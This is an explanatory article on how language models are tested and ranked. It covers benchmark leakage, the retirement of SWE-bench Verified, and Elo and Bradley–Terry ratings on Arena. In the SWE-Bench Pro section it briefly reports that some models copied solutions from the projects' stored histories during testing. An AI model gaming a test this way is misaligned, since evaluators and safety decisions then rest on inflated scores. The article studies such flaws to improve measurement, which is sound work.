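# Rankings and generated tasks as tests of language models, and what they can show about safety

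## Fixed tests and how their answers leak

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts each next token well. Most of this text is copied from the public web, and it includes encyclopaedias, forum threads, lecture notes and program code. Later rounds of training, often on examples of questions with good answers, turn the model into an assistant. Nobody can work out from the parameters alone what the finished model can do, so developers and their customers rely on tests.

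The usual test is a static benchmark, a fixed list of questions and answers given to every model. MMLU, one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. MATH has 5,000 competition problems in its test portion. People treat a score as evidence of ability, as they do with a school exam, because the questions are a small sample from a large field and a model should do about as well on the rest of the field as on the sample. That inference holds only if the model's training did not prepare it better for the sampled questions than for others in the field.

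Safety decisions depend on the same inference. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links accurate measurement to the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the argument that a model is safe to release.

### Four ways a score goes wrong

Leakage, or contamination, means that test questions, answers or close copies of them have reached a model's training data. The simplest route is verbatim copying, in which a web crawler collects test files that their creators posted publicly or that other people mirrored. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained a good part of the question's wording together with the correct answer. Because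 a page on the web may not be in a particular model's training data, they also hid one wrong answer option at a time and asked six models for its exact text. On average, the models reproduced it word for word in 14.2% of cases. Although some wrong options are easy to guess, that rate is hard to explain unless the models had been exposed to the questions.

Paraphrases and translations are harder to catch. A filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss a blog post that works through a test problem with the names changed. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewording often defeats such filters. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as showing that a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama model matched the far larger GPT-4 on tests such as MMLU. In 2024, Yao and colleagues trained models on foreign-language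 versions of English tests and saw scores on the English originals rise. Researchers call it soft contamination when training items match the test in meaning or structure but differ in wording.

A developer can also train on the test deliberately. Outsiders find this difficult to distinguish from an accident, because both leave the same traces in the model. In a milder form, which Liang and colleagues call biased overtraining, a developer who knows which subjects the popular tests cover uses no test items but trains heavily on those subjects and neglects others.

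In the last route, a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result, which can inflate the score even if the training data contains no test answers. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 50% on a test with 500 questions. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.4 points above the true rate on average. Versions of one model tend to err on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. Developers can make the same selection before entering a model on Arena, a public site that ranks models by human votes.

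### Saturation is a different fault

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Leakage can make a test saturate sooner, but either problem can occur without the other. For example, a program that generates random three-digit addition problems leaks no answers, but it is useless for comparing strong models because they all get nearly everything right.

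MMLU was the opposite case in the study by Reddy M and Karmakar. Its questions had clearly leaked, yet the test still separated the six models, none of them recent, which scored from 29% to 83% on a sample of 100 questions. It is less clear how much of that separation reflected ability. When GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe key things indirectly, average accuracy fell by 7.0 points. The two highest scorers lost 14.6 points each, and GPT-4o lost nothing. These figures are rough. With so few questions, a single model's score is uncertain by several points, and a rewrite can make a question harder as well as less familiar. The paper's own subject-by-subject table also implies an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

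Saturation and leakage also need different fixes. Harder questions solve saturation for a while, but they don't prevent leakage if they are posted on the same public sites.

### What copies of a test do to a score

Observing finished models gives only indirect evidence, because outsiders seldom know what the models were trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch on filtered web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and varied the number of copies from 0 to 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162. Models of the same size were trained on the same total amount of text, so each added copy replaced some of the web text.

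With up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of models with no exposure, which at this small size solve almost no problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to close to 100% in many configurations. The team then tested the models on two variants of the problems, one that changed the wording but kept the numbers and one that changed only the numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04% at every number of copies they checked. The models had memorized the text of the solutions but had learned no mathematics from it that these variants could detect.

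A single copy left a mark that the scores did not reveal. Besides counting correct answers, the team measured loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the official solution. They fitted the usual curve for how loss falls with computing power:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power spent on training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power increases. Without leaked copies the floor was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost every model with even one copy in its training data had a loss below 3.594, which is lower than the fitted curve predicts for a model trained without leaked copies on unlimited computing power. The exact comparison deserves little weight, because it extrapolates to infinity from five small models. Still, a leak can measurably change a model's probabilities well before it changes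 the score, and outsiders often see only the score.

It is unclear how far the thresholds apply to large models. The training recipe used 20 tokens per parameter, and one copy of the MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, a hundred copies would make up around 0.0014%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that dilution matters. When they trained some models for longer on fresh text, the advantage from leaked copies shrank. But larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. The experiment shows that leakage can produce a near-perfect score with no ability behind it, but it does not measure how many points leakage adds to a commercial model's result.

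Varying the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, may be an easy way to check for memorised answers. At zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, models reproduced memorised solutions intact. Raising it to 1 cut the scores of models exposed to 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, down to the level of models with no exposure, while lightly contaminated models lost only about half. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text.

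### Measuring overestimation from outside

Liang and colleagues tried to put a number on inflation in existing models. Their system, ArxivRoll, builds a new test every six months from recent papers on the preprint site arXiv. A program takes a passage and asks the model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or pick the sentence that comes next. The first edition drew on papers from April to September 2024 in eight fields. For each field the team compared a model's score on a public test, P, with its score on the fresh one, F:

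2 × (P − F) / (P + F)

A model with 60% on the public test and 20% on the fresh one gets a value of 1, which the paper writes as 100%. The full index averages this value over the paired tests and adds a similar term for tests without a partner. The index ranged from 0.48 to 1.41 across fourteen models, with the highest values in Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi series.

As a measure of leakage, these figures are much too high. The public tests measure knowledge and problem-solving, while the fresh ones measure how well a model can order sentences, and a model can be better at the first without having cheated. The answer format causes a worse problem. Each fresh question offers four choices, so blind guessing should earn about 25%. On the next-sentence task in computer science, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 3.4%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.8%. Lack of ability can't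 plausibly explain why the larger model scored so far below chance. It probably failed to give its answers in the required form within the 50-token limit, and the index then counted those failures as overestimation. ArxivRoll does show that public scores can be a poor guide to results on an unfamiliar task. Separating leakage from the other causes would require fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

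### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went from a standard measure to a discarded one in eighteen months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from an older benchmark of programming problems. Each task is a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the bug was fixed and must write a fix that passes a set of automated tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, says 93 software developers vetted the tasks, with three reviewing each one, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

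Leakage was a risk from the start. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, pointed out that half the fault reports dated from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. Models are routinely trained on code from such projects, whose public histories include the human repairs.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task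 description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

That share comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model that solved tasks fairly could score at most about 84%, and the leading score was already close to that. The test had also leaked. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than a task's identification number to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes.

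These faults compound each other because a model trained on the original repair can supply the unstated function name, while an equally able model that wasn't trained on it fails. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many points leakage had added to scores, so its announcement gives more reason to distrust small gains at the top of the ranking than it gives basis for correcting the ranking.

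As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories while taking the test. Filtering training data cannot prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI deals with it by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

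### The usual defences and their price

The obvious way to prevent leaks is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI favours privately written tasks but concedes that they take a lot of resources, since experts must write the questions and, for open-ended work, grade the answers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement or finding broken questions, which the SWE-bench audits suggest are common, so everyone has to trust whoever holds the questions. Even secret questions must be sent to the developer's computers if the model being tested runs there.

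Regularly replacing a test's questions lets people inspect the old ones. ArxivRoll publishes each edition after use, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, adds new ones over time. But this takes continuing work, and a new edition may be easier or harder than the last. Unless someone runs the old models on the new edition, a rise in scores from 40% to 45% could come from either better models or easier questions.

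Developers can filter test questions out of their training data, which leaves the test unchanged and takes its makers almost no work. Some test makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks a file as test material so that developers can find and exclude it. Others put the files behind a password. Canary strings work only if developers exclude the marked files and if people who copy the questions copy the string too. Developers can also search for the wording of the questions, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders who cannot see the training data cannot check whether any filtering took place.

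### Two alternatives to the fixed list

In head-to-head evaluation, two or more models get the same prompt or play the same game, and a person, another model or the rules of the game determine which did better. This requires no answer key, so the prompts can be new every day, as they are on Arena, where visitors type in their own. There is also no maximum score for the leading models to cluster near. However, the results only rank models against each other and don't show what any of them can do.

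Generated tasks still have right answers, but their questions don't come from a fixed list. One program, the generator, produces each question from random numbers and settings such as difficulty, and another, the verifier, checks the reply. Every test can then use questions that have never appeared anywhere, and the tester can raise the difficulty when scores cluster near the maximum. The method needs tasks that a program can both write and mark. Liang and colleagues note that it suits mathematical reasoning far better than translation or common-sense questions.

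## How wins and losses are turned into a rating

A record of contests becomes harder to read as more models are added. A hundred models make 4,950 possible pairings, many of which will have few contests or none. A rating system condenses the record into one number per model, chosen so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. The best-known rankings of language models use two closely related systems, Elo and Bradley–Terry.

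### Elo's formula

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess players around 1960. If competitors i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, it predicts that i will win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. After each game, the system compares the result with the prediction and adjusts the rating:

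new rᵢ = rᵢ + K × (S − P)

S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K sets the largest possible change. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1,500 beats one rated 1,600. The formula gave the lower-rated player a 36% chance, so that player gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. If the higher-rated player had won, that player would have gained only about 12 points.

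Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games matters. If two players both start at 1,500, the winner of their first game rises to 1,516 and the loser drops to 1,484. The formula now gives the leader a 55% chance of winning the second game, so if the other player wins it, that player gains 17.5 points instead of 16. The players finish at about 1,498.5 and 1,501.5, with the most recent winner 3 points ahead even though each has won one game.

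This is reasonable for chess players, because people improve and decline, and recent games are better evidence of their present strength. A larger K gives recent games more weight. But the strength of a language model with fixed parameters doesn't change between contests, so for such models the 3 points are an error.

### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, removes the dependence on order. It gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and uses the same curve as Elo in different units:

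P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points. To fit the model, one looks for the strengths that make the whole record most probable. If i beat j on wᵢⱼ occasions, that means maximising

L = Σ wᵢⱼ · log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair. The slope of L with respect to θᵢ is the number of games i won minus the number that the strengths predict it would win. At the maximum all these slopes are zero, so the fitted strengths are the ones at which every competitor's predicted total of wins equals its real total. The dates of the games appear nowhere in the calculation. Elo's update turns out to be a single step up the same slope, taken after looking at one game, as Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) explain in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*

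The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that odds multiply along a chain of models. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, which are odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. A should then beat C at 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. In Elo points the gaps add, so 147 between A and B plus 70 between B and C gives 218 after rounding. The fit can make this prediction even if A and C have never been compared, which is how a site can rank a hundred models without running every pairing. Real contests between A and C could contradict the prediction.

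Chatbot Arena, the site now called Arena, switched from online Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, gave its reasons in *Chatbot Arena*. The online ratings had varied so much with the order of the votes that the group was already shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results. It didn't need a method that works game by game, because it had the complete history of votes and most of the models never changed. Both methods gave almost the same ratings and order of models. The main improvement was in the error margins, which had been too wide because they included noise from the order of the votes.

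The new method is less suited to competitors that change. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out that an online score keeps adapting to new conditions and never settles, unlike a batch fit. Companies can alter a model without changing its name, so LMSYS began to rate dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts 57% wins for the older one. Voters may have preferred the March version. But the site had retired it in the summer, so the voters or their prompts could have changed since then, and it had never been compared with the models that arrived later. The ratings alone could not show which explanation was right. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

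Ties need an extra rule because the basic rating model has only wins and losses. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, gets the same effect by counting every vote twice and giving each side one win for a tie. This rule treats two models that always tie the same as two models that each win half of their contests. That discards a fair amount of information, since *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found that 31% of the votes in a release of 57,477 Arena votes were ties.

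### The arbitrary zero

Both formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction the same. Votes therefore cannot determine the level of the scale, and whoever publishes the ratings has to choose it. Chatbot Arena fixed one model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). The factor of 400 is also a convention.

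A rating of 1,300 on Arena is unrelated to a rating of 1,300 in chess, and a model's ratings on two leaderboards can't be compared unless the leaderboards share competitors. A rating also doesn't show which tasks a model can do, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define a safety threshold in rating points.

The same freedom is a problem within a single ranking if the contests don't link all the models. Suppose ten models have played only each other, and ten others have also played only each other. Adding 500 points to every rating in the second group wouldn't change the prediction for any contest that took place, so the data give no basis for comparing the groups. A single contest between the groups would technically connect the two scales, but the whole comparison would then depend on that one result.

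Bradley–Terry has a finite fit only if, however you divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This is a stricter requirement than connection. If a model has won every contest, raising its strength always makes the record more probable, so its best-fitting strength is infinite. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives an example with five competitors, all connected, in which the top competitor never loses and no finite fit exists.

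### More than two competitors

Some contests produce a finishing order among several models. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to these by treating the order as a series of choices. Give each competitor a positive weight s = e^θ. The chance that a competitor comes first is its weight divided by the total weight. After removing the winner, one applies the same rule to the rest to find who comes second, and so on:

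P(A, then B, then C) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C) × s_B / (s_B + s_C)

In the earlier example the weights are 3.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C. A comes first with probability 3.5/6, or 58%, and B then finishes ahead of C with probability 60%, so the order A, B, C has a 35% chance. Adding up the three orders in which A finishes ahead of C gives 78%, the same as in a contest between the two alone. The figures match because the model assumes that a third player has no effect on how the other two fare against each other, which is doubtful in any game where players can form alliances or gang up on the leader.

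### How certain a rank is

Ratings are based on a limited number of votes, and a different set of votes would give slightly different ratings. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this variation. It draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's refitted ratings is used as its confidence interval.

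Getting a range of possible ranks from rating intervals takes a further step. LMArena, as the company behind the site was then called, changed its method for this step on 14 November 2025. It now shows each model's place by score together with a rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. In the company's five-model example, C has the third-highest score. Only A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best rank is second. The intervals of all four other models reach above the bottom of C's, so its worst rank is fifth.

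The site previously showed only each model's best possible rank. That favoured new models, because a model with few votes has a wide interval and few rivals clearly above it. Under the new rule, two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can produce too many ties. If B's interval overlaps A's in the example, A's spread runs from first to second. That overlaps C's spread at second place, so A and C count as tied even though A's interval lies wholly above C's.

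On 18 December 2025 LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software that computes its leaderboard. LMArena says it runs more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because it calculates confidence intervals with a direct formula instead of the bootstrap. It also reweights the votes so that models with few contests are treated fairly. Reweighting should make little difference in a large sample if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, but otherwise the weights affect which pairings the model fits well and which it fits poorly.

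Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

| Contests | Decided by | Number removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | the game score | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
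| Chatbot Arena | a language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | expert raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two decisive Arena votes were both losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it past another version of GPT-4 into first place. Upsets like these have a large effect because the update formula uses the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.1 and a loss by 0.9, so a loss changes its rating nine times as much.

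This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Deleting two votes at random would almost never matter. Two votes were enough because the leaders were nearly tied, which a rank spread would usually show. The basketball figure also shows that this kind of fragility can occur without language models or careless voters. It is more worrying that in some arenas the confidence intervals left a single clear leader, yet removing a small share of votes still ended its sole lead.

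### When one number per model is not enough

Confidence intervals measure the noise from having too few votes. They assume that each model has a single strength against every opponent. The standard counterexample is rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, every model wins half of its games. Bradley–Terry then gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is off by 30 percentage points however many games are played. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes the limitation in terms of free parameters, since a full table of win rates for n competitors has n(n − 1)/2 of them and the model has only n − 1.

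The ratings change if a near-copy of C joins, playing exactly like C against A and B and splitting its games with C evenly. Tang and colleagues proved that when all pairings are equally common, the fit ranks competitors by average win rate. B now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average rises to 60%. A has two opponents it usually loses to, so its average falls to 40%. The two copies of C stay at 50%. Solving for the strengths puts B about 106 points ahead of A, which implies that B beats A 65% of the time, even though A and B play as before and A still wins 80% of their games.

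The fit can mislead even without a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case in which, at one setting, A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. B takes first place because its average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, even though A tends to beat both of the others. This record is transitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and A tends to beat C. But Bradley–Terry also requires the gaps between strengths to add up, and here A's advantage over C is much smaller than the sum of A's advantage over B and B's over C.

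Redundant prompts can distort a ranking in the same way as redundant models. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models gradually specialised in the skill that was most common among the prompts. The team, at Google DeepMind, proposes ratings based on the equilibrium of a game between models and prompts, designed so that duplicates carry no extra weight. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points to an older remedy, a voting rule called Ranked Pairs, under which adding clones does not change which model comes first. The drawback of both remedies is that a rating that does not reflect how often people ask for something does not describe what a typical user will experience.

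### How far real contests depart from a single scale

A fitting program will produce a ranking from almost any record, including random results, so a ranking alone is not evidence that the models differ along one scale. Luo and Liu show this with two sets of results for the same eight pairings among five competitors. In one set, the fitted scores account for 86% of the variation, and only 28 of 65,536 ways of reversing the results give as good a fit. In the other, the wins are mostly circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The scores account for 6% of the variation, and 90% of the random reversals fit at least as well, but the calculation still ranks one competitor first.

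The evidence suggests that Arena votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but only slightly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* analysed 15,001 votes, excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models. It found that 4.2% of the variation between pairs could not be reproduced by any single set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was exactly true and only chance created cycles. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008). After correction for noise, using one score per model lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit.

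Tang and colleagues came to a similar view with a much larger set of 1.5 million Arena contests among 129 models. They tested the Bradley–Terry model on Arena and on records from seven games, including chess, tennis and Go, and rejected it on all eight. The Arena rejection is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests, because that value comes from a second form of their test, and the standard form found no violation there. They also used several rating systems to predict each result in advance and scored the errors, where lower is better and coin tossing scores 0.693. On the Arena data, Elo scored 0.6607, a version with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, and a full table of pairwise win rates scored 0.6619. A simple rating system can predict better than a flexible one, even when its assumptions are wrong, because it has fewer numbers to estimate from the same games.

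However, good predictions on average don't guarantee a correct order. Tang and colleagues also show that if some pairings are much more common than others, Elo can rank competitors in the wrong order even when a true order exists and the data is unlimited. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that in early Arena votes, GPT-4 was clearly first, beating each of the other selected models more than half of the time, but the win rates did not fit any consistent order of all the models. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since the comparison uses raw win rates.

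Disagreement between voters can create cycles even when each voter is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this old voting paradox as an explanation for inconsistent choices by language models themselves. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies it to Arena, whose method assumes that the chance of one model beating another does not depend on who is voting. If users want different things, there may be no single quality for the score to measure.

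Rankings seem to depend partly on the language of the votes. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last of 52 models in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that a set of five rankings covered over 96% of votes at a level of accuracy where the global ranking covered 21%. This comparison favours the set of five because it counts a vote as covered if any one of the rankings predicts it. Two opposite rankings could meet that standard even if voters did not fall into real groups. Some language groups had as few as 50 votes, so individual placings within them are not very reliable.

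How voters are found may matter too. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) collected comparisons inside working apps and found that they fitted a single scale better than Chatbot Arena's crowdsourced votes did.

When a language model acts as judge, researchers can ask it about all three pairings on the same prompt and check for cycles directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent triples on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, most often when the three models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Deciding each pairing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance on these comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, measured rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

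Most of this inconsistency disappears when results are totalled over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over a set of prompts, showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and found no cycles between models. But the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent with one another, so rankings based on win rates against one baseline model changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

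Results are even more consistent when the models differ widely in strength. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) had 11 models debate the answers to exam questions and found more than 98% of the outcomes transitive. The stronger model typically won 70% to 90% of the time, so noise was unlikely to reverse a result. The gaps are far smaller at the top of a leaderboard. When Hays, Li and colleagues wrote *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the first-ranked model on Arena was winning just 58% of its contests against the twentieth.

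### Entering the same model twice

When ratings are close, developers can also gain by entering near-identical models, even if Bradley–Terry describes the voters perfectly. Each copy is rated on different votes, so the copies' ratings differ by chance, and the developer can advertise the highest-rated one. The same selection effect inflates a benchmark score when a developer tests ten versions and publishes the best.

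Hays and colleagues estimated the gain by treating Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as true and simulating votes from them. With one extra copy, some models' best placing rose by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair and for models with many rivals at almost the same score. More votes shrink the effect, but they would not help in the rock-paper-scissors example, because there the copies change the average opponent.

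The proposed remedy requires developers to rank their own entries in advance. If a model scores higher than an entry its developer ranked above it, the system lowers the model's score to match that entry's. A developer with two identical copies has to guess which will be luckier, so the second copy brings almost no advantage. But developers may not know which of their models are better, or may have reasons to misstate the order. One variant therefore ignores the developer's ranking wherever the votes already separate two models.

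### Codeforces ratings

Developers also report Elo-style ratings from Codeforces, a site where people compete to solve programming problems against the clock. These ratings have an anchor that Arena's lack, because the model is placed among human contestants who already have ratings. To rate a model from one contest, evaluators find the place m it would have taken among the n human entrants and solve for the rating r that makes this place the expected one:

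m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the chance that human i finishes ahead of someone rated r. A higher r makes the sum smaller, so a program can find the right r by repeated guesses.

Published ratings vary widely. DeepSeek reported 2,029 for its R1 model and later 1,530 for the same version. In *When Elo Lies* (February 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues looked for causes of such differences by running five models on eight contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, of which Division 1 is the hardest.

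The order of submissions was one cause, because Codeforces penalises wrong attempts that come before a correct one. If a model writes three solutions and one of them works, the evaluator has to decide whether it was submitted first, with no penalty, or last, after two failures. The largest reported effect of this choice was 394 rating points, for Qwen3-235B in one contest. The usual effect is modest but grows with the number of attempts. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average shift was 17 points with the fewest solutions per problem and 70 with the most.

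The choice of division made a bigger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. Under the rating formula, a competitor with that large a lead should win more than 99% of the time, yet both ratings belong to the same model. A rating is supposed to correct for the strength of the opposition, so the gap suggests that a model's strength relative to people depends heavily on the kind of problem. But with only two contests per division, luck must account for part of the gap. The model was also rated only 1,098 and 909 in two Division 1 contests, so its ratings don't steadily rise or fall with difficulty.

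Repeating the test showed that luck can have a large effect on ratings. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 over the eight contests in one run and 1,483 in another, a difference of 349 points on identical problems. Kimi K2 was much steadier, staying between 1,919 and 1,948. Ratings for single contests varied most. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in its first run and none in another, a difference of 1,348 points.

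## Ratings decided by human voters and AI judges

Arena has ranked models by human votes since 2023. In June 2026 it reported that more than 10 million people used it each month, and that users had held 700 million conversations and cast 82 million votes. It keeps separate rankings for text, images, video, web design and several other kinds of work.

### One contest, from prompt to rating

A visitor types any prompt they like. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one or calling it a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. If an answer reveals which model wrote it, the site discards the vote. Every other vote counts as one result in the Bradley–Terry fit.

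Arena's published rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require every contest to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of contests to be between two public models. Public models normally have equal chances of selection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that, in one set of Arena votes, prompts hardly ever recur across different pairs of models. Two models with similar ratings have therefore mostly answered different questions from different people. Random selection evens out these differences if there are enough votes.

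On 22 November 2026 the text ranking covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,512 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came fifth with 1,507. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. These gaps are small. Based on the ratings, Carbon would be expected to win 55% of contests against the model in 15th place, which is 34 points behind, and 51% against Argon.

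### What fresh prompts prevent

With new prompts and no answer key, verbatim leakage of the kind found in SWE-bench Verified has little to work on.

But a developer can still train a model on the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors tend to write and the kinds of answers they tend to choose. Arena's own researchers have shown how well this can work with images. In October 2026 Arena described a training method that combined 5 million of the site's votes with explicit quality criteria and lifted an existing image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. People presumably liked the new images better, but the model learned from the choices of the same crowd that then judged it, so its rank is weaker evidence of how other people would judge its images.

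### Separating style from substance

Voters choose the answer they like, but they often can't tell whether it is correct. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar point of tax law can only compare the two answers with each other, so a long, neatly formatted one may win because it looks thorough.

In August 2024 the LMSYS team introduced style control, which adds terms for an answer's appearance to the rating model:

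P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

The x values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The value for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that one unit is a typical difference. The program fits the β values together with the strengths θ. A model's published rating comes from θ alone, which estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

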